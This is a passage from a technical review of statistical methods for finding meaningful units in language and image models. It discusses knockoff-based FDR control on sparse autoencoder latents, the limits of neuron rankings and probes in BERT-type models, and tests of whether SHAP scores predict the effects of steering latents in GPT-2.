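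When the units are independent, a shuffled copy is practically a valid knockoff. For correlated units that are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation matrix Σ, Candès and colleagues instead draw the knockoffs from a normal distribution with mean X − XΣ⁻¹D and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries s_j. Each knockoff then has the same correlations with the other units as its original does, and a correlation of 1 − s_j with the original.

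A larger s_j is better, because a unit can't score clearly higher than a knockoff that is almost a copy of it. The simplest construction, equicorrelated, gives every unit the same value, s = min(2λ, 1), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. One pair of latents with a correlation of 0.99 limits λ to at most 0.01 and s to at most 0.02, so every knockoff in the table has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original. Candès and colleagues warn that this construction has very low power in wide tables, and they offer slower ones that allow larger values of s.

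### The statistic W and the knockoff+ threshold

The researcher trains one probe on all 2p columns and computes

W_j = (importance of unit j) − (importance of its knockoff).

With an L1 probe, the importance is usually the absolute weight. Random-forest scores also work, because W_j only has to change sign when unit j and its knockoff are swapped.

If unit j is null, the swap doesn't change the joint distribution of the columns and the label, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The signs of all the null units behave like independent coin flips. The negative values therefore show how many null units to expect among the positive ones. For any t, the number of null units with W ≥ t should be close to the number with W ≤ −t, which cannot be more than the total number of units with W ≤ −t. The knockoff+ threshold is the smallest t for which

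(1 + number of units with W ≤ −t) / (number of units with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

where q is the target FDR. The procedure selects every unit with W at or above that t.

Candès and colleagues prove that the FDR is then at most q for any number of units and examples. They assume that the rows are independent draws from one distribution and that the researcher knows the distribution of the units exactly. The bound applies to the average over repeated studies, so a single list can contain a share of null units larger than q.

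The added 1 makes the method unsuitable for short lists. Even if no unit has a negative W, the ratio is 1/N for N selected units, so with q = 0.1 the procedure selects at least ten units or none. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) describes this as a threshold phenomenon that leaves knockoffs with almost no power when fewer than 1/q variables are detectable. If only five latents carry a property, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a better choice, provided valid p-values are available.

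Such p-values take a lot of computation for conditional relevance. The conditional randomization test, also from Candès and colleagues, redraws one unit's values many times given the other units and recomputes that unit's importance each time. In a simulation with 400 examples and 600 variables, it had more power than knockoffs but took about three years of processor time, compared with six hours for knockoffs.

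### Knockoffs and shadow features

Suppose unit A has a standard normal distribution and the label is positive whenever A is above zero. Unit B is A plus independent noise with the same variance. The table uses equicorrelated knockoffs and shows how well each column predicts the label by itself.

| Column | Correlation with A | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100% |
| Shuffled copy of A | 0 | 50% |
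| Knockoff of A | 0.41 | 64% |
| B | 0.71 | 75% |
| Shuffled copy of B | 0 | 50% |
| Knockoff of B | 0.71 | 75% |

With enough data and trees, Boruta should confirm both A and B, because shuffling B breaks its link to A and therefore to the label. B's knockoff keeps the link to A, so it predicts the label just as well as B. A predicts the label much better than its own knockoff does, but B adds no information about the label once A is known. B is therefore null in the knockoff sense, and its W is as likely to be negative as positive.

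Barber and Candès tested the knockoff procedure with shuffled copies in place of knockoffs. They simulated 300 examples of 100 variables, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair, and made the outcome depend on the first 30. At a target FDR of 20%, the FDR over 1,000 trials was 12.29% with knockoffs and 45.61% with shuffled copies. The 70 null variables have a correlation of about 0.51 with the outcome because each is correlated with all 30 real ones, whose correlation with the outcome is only about 0.55. The shuffled copies have a correlation of about zero with the outcome, so null variables too easily score higher than their copies.

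Those extra selections are errors only if the question is conditional, meaning whether a variable adds information about the outcome given the other variables. An all-relevant method should return all 70 null variables, and anyone trying to remove sentiment from a layer needs that longer list. Knockoffs are better for separating a latent that carries sentiment from latents that are only correlated with it. For example, a film latent may be associated with positive reviews only because praise often occurs near mentions of films, and a conditional test can exclude the film latent if the praise latent is also in the table.

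Knockoffs do not produce a minimal set either. If two latents are exact duplicates, each is null given the other, so the procedure has no basis for selecting either one, even if they are the only source of information about the label. Conversely, selecting the noise reader from the first section would be correct, because it is conditionally relevant.

Grouping helps with near-duplicates. In a study of Crohn's disease, Candès and colleagues had data on 377,749 genetic variants from 4,913 people, and many of the variants were almost interchangeable. They clustered the correlated variants, used 20% of the people to pick one representative per cluster, and tested the representatives. They made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis of the same data. A researcher could cluster latents in the same way, but would lose detail just as Boruta does when it shuffles whole blocks of columns.

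### The experiment on Pythia-70M

Enkhbayar took 4,096 examples from the training set of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and recorded the latent activations of an SAE trained on the residual stream at layer 3. Enkhbayar does not specify whether the values for each example come from one token or from a summary of all its tokens. The SAE has 32,768 latents, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix from 4,096 examples, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

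Equicorrelated Gaussian knockoffs were then generated for the 512 latents, using the latents' covariance matrix over the same sentences. An L1 logistic regression was fitted to the resulting 1,024 columns, and W was each latent's absolute weight minus that of its knockoff. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. With a target FDR of 0.1, the knockoff+ threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

With 129 latents selected, the threshold formula requires (1 + n)/129 to be at most 0.1, where n is the number of latents in the negative tail, with W at or below −0.158. So n is at most 11. Unless two latents tie, n is exactly 11, because the procedure takes the lowest threshold that passes, and with only ten a lower one would have passed. The estimated share of null latents among the 129 is therefore 12/129, or 9.3%.

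Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the examined latents carry information relevant to the task and 75% do not. The 75% claim does not follow, because a latent can miss the threshold if the test lacks power or if other latents already contain its information. The signs of W also suggest that more than 25% are relevant, since W was positive for 332 latents and negative or zero for 180. If null latents were equally likely to have positive or negative signs, at most about 180 of the positive ones would be null, leaving at least 150 or so that are not.

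The paper also overinterprets the most negative values of W. It describes the latents with these values as misleading for the task because their knockoffs did better. But about half of all null latents should do worse than their knockoffs, and the largest gaps are what chance would produce. A second draw of knockoffs might well reverse the signs of these values.

Enkhbayar also cites a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.40 as evidence of a real separation. The ratio is the mean W of the selected latents divided by the mean absolute W of the rest, which is partly circular because the latents were selected by their W. Taking the top quarter of random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero would give a ratio of about 2. A ratio of 5.40 is consistent with real signal, but the paper's benchmark of 2 to 3 for a meaningful ratio is too low for this comparison.

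W is also a poor guide to the relative importance of the selected latents, because it is measured in units of probe weight and the procedure as described centres the latents without rescaling them. The top latent, number 8905, has an average activation of 0.195, about an eighth of the runner-up's 1.525. Small values inflate a column's weight, as in the random-column test, so latent 8905 may rank first because of its scale. The guarantee is unaffected, because a latent and its knockoff have the same scale.

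### Gaussian knockoffs for latents that are often zero

The FDR guarantee requires the true distribution of the latents, which is clearly not normal. SAE latents are usually zero or positive. The ten with the highest W were inactive on between 26% and 95% of inputs, even though they came from a group chosen for high activity. A Gaussian knockoff is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges the Gaussian stand-in in the abstract, but in the introduction promises finite-sample control without assuming normality.

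*Controlling the False Discovery Rate for Binary Feature Selection via Knockoff* (2018) notes that the theorem does not hold exactly if knockoffs match only the means and covariances of non-Gaussian features. *When knockoffs fail* (Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2024) proposes diagnosing such cases by testing whether a classifier can tell the original data from data with swapped columns. For SAE latents, the classifier would only need to check whether a value is exactly zero.

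Knockoffs can still limit false discoveries when the swap condition fails. Candès and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from chosen variables in real genetic data, where every variable is 0, 1 or 2. Approximate knockoffs kept the FDR under control even when the researchers deliberately distorted the covariance estimate. *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied Gaussian knockoffs to HIV mutations, which are categorical, and the FDR stayed near or below the 20% target in almost all cases.

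Fan and colleagues also prove that Gaussian knockoffs control the FDR as the sample grows, under certain conditions, if W depends only on means and covariances. The theorem covers differences in correlation with the label and, if the outcome follows a linear model, differences in least-squares weights. They conjecture that if W uses more than the first two moments, the knockoffs must match more moments too. The theorem doesn't cover L1 logistic regression, so it doesn't guarantee FDR control for the Pythia result.

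This mismatch can cause errors. Suppose unit A has a standard normal distribution, the label is positive when A is far from zero in either direction, and unit B is A² plus independent noise. B is null because A already determines the label. But A and B are uncorrelated, so a Gaussian knockoff of B, which copies only the correlations, is noise unrelated to the label. A linear probe cannot use A, so it relies on B. B then scores higher than its knockoff in nearly every sample, and the procedure wrongly selects it. Latents can have nonlinear relationships of this kind because the SAE's encoder is nonlinear.

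Blain and colleagues found that the usual ways of generating knockoffs break the swap condition in common settings, especially when variables depend strongly on one another, which can make error control fail. The true FDR of Enkhbayar's list is therefore unknown. It might be close to 10%, as in the genetic and HIV data, or well above it.

Estimating the distribution of the latents requires no labels, so a researcher can run the language model on millions of unlabelled sentences, an advantage most fields lack. *Robust inference with knockoffs* (2018) links the possible increase in FDR to the errors in each variable's estimated distribution given the others, so a better estimate improves the guarantee. Blain and colleagues built their knockoffs by predicting each variable from all the others instead of assuming normality, which restored error control in their simulations and in tests based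 on brain scans.

The artificial-outcome test that Candès and colleagues ran would also be easy to repeat on SAE latents. A researcher would choose, for example, 50 latents, generate labels from them, run the whole procedure and count how many of the selected latents were not among the 50. This would measure the false discovery rate for this SAE and this probe, whether or not the theoretical guarantee applies to them.

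Little similar work has followed. Guo and colleagues cite Enkhbayar's paper in their 2026 study of how researchers discover SAE features, but no replication or corrected version seems to have appeared. *Semi-knockoffs*, a general method presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, tests conditional independence with finite-sample guarantees for any predictive model. It was not developed for SAE latents, but it avoids splitting the data into training and test sets, a step that reduces statistical power.

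### What the 129 latents have in common

Even with perfect error control, the list would support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. The experiment tests each latent conditional on 511 others, not on all 32,767 others in the SAE. A selected latent may therefore add nothing beyond the rest of the SAE, because an excluded latent may carry the same information. The activity filter ignores the labels, so it does not bias the test. It probably removed some informative latents, though, since two of the ten highest W values belong to latents active on only 5–7% of inputs.

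The evidence that the latents predict sentiment is also weak. Enkhbayar reports 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences but gives no accuracy for held-out ones. This result comes from the probe with all 1,024 columns according to the text, but from a probe with only the 129 selected latents according to a figure caption. Fitting 1,024 columns of pure noise to 4,096 random labels by least squares would give a training accuracy of about 72%, while 129 columns would give about 57%. An L1 penalty would lower both numbers. If the text is right, much of the 77.4% could be overfitting.

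All the results come from a single random seed. Another draw of the knockoffs would change W for every latent, so latents near the threshold could easily enter or leave the list. Repeating the draw 20 times and reporting how often each latent passes would take little computation.

Enkhbayar presents the method as a way to identify "genuine computational patterns", but the experiment doesn't involve Pythia's computation after layer 3. The outcome is a human label, so a latent could be selected even if it is a dead end as described in the first section. Enkhbayar concedes in the discussion that selection doesn't necessarily imply causal importance.

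### Critical neurons in image classifiers

In an earlier study, *NeuCEPT*, Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) applied Model-X knockoffs to image classifiers, with the network's own output as the outcome, to find what they call critical neurons. For each layer, they looked for the smallest set of neurons that holds all of the layer's information about the score of a chosen class. They then grouped the images of that class by the activity of these neurons, to see whether the network reached the same answer in different ways.

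In Inception-v3, a large image classifier, one group of goldfish pictures mostly showed a single fish and another showed a shoal. A neuron that separated the two groups was not among the most active for goldfish, so a ranking by average activation would have missed it. In CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, 60.6% of the positive predictions were correct overall. The method found one group of 180 positive predictions of which 91.3% were correct, and another of 150 of which 36.7% were correct. The explanation maps for the less reliable group highlighted the edge of the image instead of the lungs.

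Testing such groups is difficult because nobody knows the true mechanisms. Vu and colleagues therefore tried to build known ones into a network. They trained a small classifier to recognise handwritten digits, then retrained it to distinguish only even from odd. They expected it to keep recognising individual digits as an intermediate step. They trained a second network from scratch on the even-odd task. They then clustered the images by the activity of each network's selected neurons and measured how mixed the digits were within each cluster.

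For even numbers in the pretrained network, the clusters matched the digits best when there were five, one for each even digit. Its clusters were also consistently purer than those from the network trained from scratch, while neurons chosen by other methods showed no clear difference at some layers. A larger network that sorted photographs into animals and objects gave similar but less distinct results. Vu and colleagues also ran ablation tests with different levels of noise, and in most cases their neurons had more predictive power than those chosen by other methods.

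The clustering test shows that the selected neurons carry information about individual digits, but not that the network uses this information to decide between even and odd. The retrained network could have kept its digit neurons without relying on them. The ablation tests are better evidence that the network uses the neurons, because they measure how ablating them affects the classifier's accuracy. The knockoffs in this study have the same weakness as those in Pythia, since their guarantee depends on the distribution of the activations.

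Using the network's output as the outcome still brings the statistical question closer to the causal one. In a network that runs strictly layer by layer, the output is a fixed function of any one layer's activations. If the output varies with a neuron while the rest of its layer stays the same, changing that neuron must change the output for at least some inputs. This test would not show the size or direction of the effect, and a neuron with an exact duplicate could affect the output without passing it.

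The argument also holds only if the table contains the whole layer. For Pythia, that would mean every latent at every token position, plus the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A table of 512 latents is far from complete. Even so, replacing the human label with the model's preference between a positive and a negative next word would be a simple improvement, because the test would then at least concern something Pythia computes.

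## Grammar neurons in BERT-type models: what a probe finds and what the model uses

Grammar is convenient for testing whether a model uses its high-ranked units, because a change in one grammatical attribute shows up in a single word. For example, if an intervention on tense neurons turns "makes" into "made", it has changed the tense and kept the verb. Researchers started ranking neurons for grammar in 2018, first in recurrent networks and then in BERT and similar transformers. Newer models have replaced the ones they studied, so the results from before 2025 are now of historical interest, but the problems these researchers found with neuron rankings still apply to SAE latents.

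### Ranking neurons by probe weight

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues ranked the neurons of recurrent networks that translated text or predicted the next word. They counted each dimension of a layer's output as a neuron. Their table had one row per word, labelled with the word's tag, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. They trained a logistic probe with an elastic net penalty, which combines L1 and L2 penalties.

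The probe has one weight for each pair of neuron and tag. For each tag, the ranking algorithm takes the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they make up a small share of the tag's total weight. It then raises that share in steps, adding new neurons to the end of the ranking each time. By this measure, the names of months needed only a couple of neurons, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen. The ranking, like SHAP on a linear probe, depends on how the probe's regularization penalty spreads weight across neurons.

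Researchers can test such a ranking by ablation, either in the probe or in the model. In the probe, they set columns of the table to zero and measure how well the probe still predicts the tag. In the model, they set the neurons to zero while the model runs and measure the change in its output.

With all the neurons of the translation model, the probe tagged 93.5% of English words correctly. Without retraining, it tagged 69.8% correctly with only the top 10% of neurons and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%. This gap is partly circular evidence for the ranking, because the bottom neurons are the ones with the smallest weights, and a probe that must rely on them alone is bound to fail. When Dalvi's team retrained the probe on the selected neurons, the top 10% reached 89.1% and the bottom 10% reached 80.6%. The gap shrank from 54 points to 8.5 because the low-ranked neurons also held a lot of information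 about grammar. Much of that information is just the identity of the word. Giving every word its most frequent tag, without using any neurons, was 91.6% accurate.

Removing neurons hurt translation most when the ranking used no grammar labels. Dalvi and colleagues trained three copies of the translation model on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5%) to zero lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. Zeroing neurons in the order of the probe's ranking did less damage than starting from the top of this cross-model ranking, but more than starting from the bottom. Neither comparison included random neurons. BLEU also measures overall translation quality, so a drop does not show that the zeroed neurons affect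 grammar specifically.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ranked neurons in BERT and three other models the same way, then ablated them in the probe. For part-of-speech tags in BERT, accuracy was 96.0% with all 9,984 neurons, 90.2% with the top fifth, 28.5% with a random fifth and 16.9% with the bottom fifth. They had chosen the strength of the two penalties partly to maximise the gap between the top and bottom fifths, so a wide gap was to be expected. A probe retrained on the top 400 neurons reached 95.9%, so a probe needs few neurons, but other sets of 400 might have done nearly as well.

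### Separating the ranking from the probe

A test of this kind scores the ranking and the probe together. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argued in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* that badly chosen neurons can get higher accuracy with a strong probe than well-chosen neurons get with a weak one. They therefore tested every ranking with two different probes.

Their main model was M-BERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and they repeated the experiments on XLM-R, another multilingual model. They studied 13 attributes, including gender, number, tense and case, in nine languages. They tested layers 2, 7 and 12, each with 768 neurons, for a total of 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

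They compared three rankings. The first, Linear, orders neurons by their average absolute weight in a linear probe. Gaussian fits a normal distribution to the activations for each attribute value, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves classification. Probeless uses no probe and scores each neuron by how much its average differs between attribute values:

r_j = Σ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|,

where q_j(z) is neuron j's average over words with value z, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, this is equivalent to ranking by the difference between two averages.

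Probeless tests how relevant each neuron is on its own, so neurons that respond only to noise score about zero, but it can miss neurons that matter only in combination. It also favours neurons with large activations, because it doesn't divide a neuron's score by the spread of its activations.

In almost half of the 156 settings, accuracy followed the expected order whichever probe was used, with each ranking's top neurons above random neurons and random neurons above the bottom ones. In the rest, the choice of probe could affect accuracy more than the ranking did. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random neurons, or even with the bottom of a ranking, than the linear probe did with its own top neurons. In other settings, the Gaussian probe failed because few informative neurons had a normal distribution, and the linear probe did better with poor neurons than the Gaussian probe did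 with its best.

Holding the probe fixed makes the rankings easier to judge. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with Gaussian's ranking than with its own. For larger sets, its own ranking worked better. Probeless's ranking usually gave lower accuracy than either. One likely reason is that Probeless scores neurons one at a time and can fill the top of its list with near-duplicates, while Gaussian picks each neuron for what it adds to those already chosen.

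### Changing one attribute of a word

To test whether the model uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed them inside the model, let the later layers run and looked at the predicted word. They counted how often the prediction kept the input word's lemma (its dictionary form) but changed the value of the targeted attribute. For example, if the input is "makes" and the intervention targets tense, "made" counts as a success, but "make" and "prepared" do not. They measured this in English, Spanish and French, for which software could analyse the predicted words.

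Ablation was mostly ineffective. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors did appear, the predictions were mostly common words or punctuation. The order of ablation made no clear difference, and in some settings the bottom of a ranking gave better results than the top.

They had more success with shifting neurons towards another attribute value. To change a word from value z to value z′, they replaced neuron j's activation h_j with

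h_j + α_j · (q_j(z′) − q_j(z)).

The coefficient α_j was 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 down the ranking. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking produced the right lemma with the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, and the total error rate was 49%. Setting the same neurons to zero produced none of these changes and an error rate of 1%.

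They added neurons to the shift until the success rate levelled off. The table gives the success rate and number of neurons at that point, averaged here over eight language-attribute pairs in three layers.

| Ranking | M-BERT, right lemma and wrong value | M-BERT, neurons shifted | XLM-R, right lemma and wrong value | XLM-R, neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21% | 93 | 20% | 79 |
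| Gaussian | 16% | 91 | 9% | 90 |
| Probeless | 25% | 59 | 20% | 51 |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for small probes but the worst for changing the output. Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 M-BERT settings, although it was usually the weakest at probing. In XLM-R, Probeless tied with Linear on average but needed fewer neurons. For English tense, however, Linear beat Probeless in all three layers of both models.

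Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. The difference between Gaussian and the other rankings supports their broader point that encoded and used information are not the same. But the comparison favours Probeless, because the size of the shift depends on the same difference between averages that Probeless ranks by. For an attribute with two values, the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking are the 50 that the intervention moves furthest. The intervention would barely move a noise reader that Linear ranked high. Probeless also caused the most errors of other kinds, as expected from a larger disturbance. Giving every ranking the same total shift would be a fairer test.

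A coefficient of 8 is also very large, since a coefficient of 1 would already move an average singular word to the plural average. The top neurons therefore probably took values that never occur in normal text. The results show that pushing these neurons can change an attribute, but not that the model normally uses them. Ablation may have failed because other neurons carry the same information, as in the earlier example of two nodes that both copy the input.

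The task also limits the conclusion, because the original word was always in the input and the model could succeed by copying it. The neurons that help it copy "makes" may not be the ones that help it choose between "makes" and "make" from the rest of the sentence.

### Control tasks

Part of the Gaussian probe's accuracy came from memorising which words have which tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

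On ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), probably because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

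Control tasks help distinguish a good probe from a good set of neurons, but they can't show whether the model uses the neurons. They are also a poor way to evaluate a ranking. Durrani and colleagues found that selectivity for part-of-speech tags in BERT rose from 14.5 with all neurons to 31.7 with the top 400, and took this as support for their selection. But a probe with 400 inputs can memorise much less than one with 9,984, so a random set of 400 might show a similar rise.

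*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags don't resemble natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, although an earlier test had shown the opposite. Activations encode word identity, so a probe's success on random tags may come partly from the activations.

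Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when copied into another run. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, with AUROC higher by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other.

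### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a model uses an attribute, researchers can also remove all linear traces of it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict the attribute from BERT's activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common value. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions instead.

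A probe can easily read an attribute even when removing it has no effect on word prediction. One probe identified the starts of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information from the last layer left word prediction accuracy at about 94%. Across six attributes, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word prediction accuracy works out to about −0.09. Six attributes are too few to show that the two are unrelated in general, but the phrase result shows that high probe accuracy doesn't imply that the model uses the attribute to predict words.

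When the word to be predicted was hidden, removing information about coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell much more for conjunctions (from 78.0% to 4.3%) than for nouns (from 42.9% to 34.3%).

The size of these effects depends heavily on the removal method. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with the original method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), and two more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Mean projection removes one direction per tag, the difference between that tag's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linear information about an attribute while changing the activations less. BERT predicted visible words with 94.1% accuracy before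 information about detailed part-of-speech tags was removed, and the table shows its accuracy afterward.

| Removal method | Directions removed | Accuracy after removing the tags | Accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| INLP, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

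In the repeat with INLP, random removal damaged BERT's predictions more than removing the tags did, for both detailed parts of speech and syntactic relations. This control is not very informative, because removing 765 random directions from a list of 768 numbers leaves almost nothing. With the newer methods, random removal had almost no effect, while removing the tags still made predictions worse. BERT's predictions therefore depend on this information, but the original study overstated how much.

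Even a precise removal method also takes out anything that correlates linearly with the tags, and it leaves nonlinear information in place. Later layers can sometimes recover information removed from an earlier layer. When Elazar's team removed coarse part-of-speech information from any of BERT's first seven layers with the words visible, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their normal accuracy.

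Amnesic probing also does not rank neurons, because each direction it removes usually combines many of them. It can show that BERT uses part-of-speech information, but not which neurons carry it.

### Sparse probes

Searching directly for the best small set of neurons can keep a probe from hiding a bad ranking. Gurnee and colleagues did this in 2023 for more than 100 properties, including grammatical ones, in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared several selection methods and retrained the same kind of logistic probe on each selection, so differences in accuracy came from the choice of neurons.

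Simple selection did almost as well as the exact search. A single neuron chosen by the difference between class averages had an F1 score of 0.832, compared with 0.831 for the exact search and 0.573 for a random neuron. With eight neurons, the scores were 0.890 for class averages, 0.902 for the exact search and 0.755 for random neurons, while choosing the largest weights of an L1 probe gave 0.906. Class averages took 0.3 seconds to compute, and the search took 53 seconds. However, the search covered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages and often hit its one-minute limit, so it might have missed better combinations.

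Some of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found also affected the model's predictions. Setting one French-language neuron to zero in the smallest Pythia model raised its prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, ablating a comparable neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Ablating single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, had very little effect on the model's answers. The researchers suggest that other neurons may compensate, or that these neurons only respond to a fact the model has already computed, in which case the rest of the model might not use their output.

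### SAE latents chosen by class averages

Class-mean difference is still a common way to choose SAE latents for a probe, for example in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026). If latents correspond to the model's concepts, a few well-chosen ones should make good probes, especially when training examples are few.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activations differed most between classes and trained an L1-regularized logistic probe on them. The baselines were five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained on the model's ordinary activations.

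For each dataset, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, so that SAE probes wouldn't get credit for a lucky test result. When they added SAE probes to the options, they ended up picking one for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement with few training examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

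The strength of the baseline mattered as much as the choice of latents. When both methods used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use each latent's maximum over the whole text, which gave them more of the text than the baseline had. Once the baseline could learn which tokens to use, this fell to 8.7%. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that more favourable studies also differ in how they select latents, combine tokens and train classifiers, so their results need not contradict these.

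High-ranked latents could also reflect quirks of the dataset. One latent separated human from ChatGPT writing with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. Logistic regression on ordinary activations picked up the same shortcut, so SAEs were not needed to find it. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but did much worse when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French (0.64).

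Later work has confirmed the gap between probes and SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tested both on artificial activations whose true features are known. Logistic probes on the activations detected these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best SAE. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduced a new SAE design that improved only marginally on older SAEs across the same 113 datasets.

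These comparisons measure detection, so the selected latents may still be useful for changing the model's output. But they weaken the argument that a latent that predicts a label well must be one of the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) weakens it further by testing SAEs whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting values throughout training. Probes on five latents from these SAEs did only 3–8% worse than probes on five latents from fully trained ones.

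## Sentiment latents in GPT-2: SHAP rankings tested by intervention

In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether SHAP finds SAE latents that the language model itself uses. They scored latents with SHAP and several other methods, changed the same latents inside GPT-2 Small, and measured how well the scores predicted the change in the model's output. Sentiment suits this test because earlier work shows that models of this kind use it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) identified a direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models that tracks sentiment. Adding negative multiples of it made a model continue a positive film review more and more negatively.

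### Scores from a probe, effects from the model

The texts come from SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Xie and Al-Moubayed randomly split its training set into 47,144 texts for training the probes, 10,102 for validation, and 10,103 for scoring and interventions. Hugging Face's *Stanford Sentiment Treebank v2* lists 67,349 training rows but only 11,855 sentences in the whole corpus, so most rows must be phrases cut from longer sentences, such as "hide new secretions from the parental units". Phrases from the same sentence can end up in different parts of the split, so the probes would probably be somewhat less accurate on entirely new sentences.

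The linear probe took all 32,768 latents at each text's last token as input and classified 76.1% of the validation texts correctly. The second probe, a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units, was 73.5% accurate. It used only the 116 latents that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and a nonzero value on at least 5% of validation texts. This filter removes more than 90% of the latents that the linear probe uses, so the main results apply only to fairly common latents.

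Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP with two gradient methods. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the actual input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the distance from the baseline. In a linear probe, the gradient is the same everywhere and equals the weights, so both methods give each latent its weight times its distance from the background mean, which is also its SHAP value. The three methods can therefore disagree only on the neural probe. The simplest alternative was the raw probe weight or, for the neural probe, the overall size of a latent's incoming weights, which has no sign.

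In the main test, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered each of the 116 latents in turn at the last token. They measured the change in GPT-2's tendency to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word, averaged over many texts. They then computed two rank correlations for each method. Importance faithfulness compares the absolute score with the absolute effect to measure whether high-ranked latents have large effects. Directional faithfulness compares the signed score with the signed effect to measure whether the score predicts which word a latent promotes.

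### Effect size and direction

An asterisk marks the results that remain significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction at a false discovery rate of 5%.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with effect size | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
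| Neural | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural | Size of incoming weights | −0.011 | no sign |

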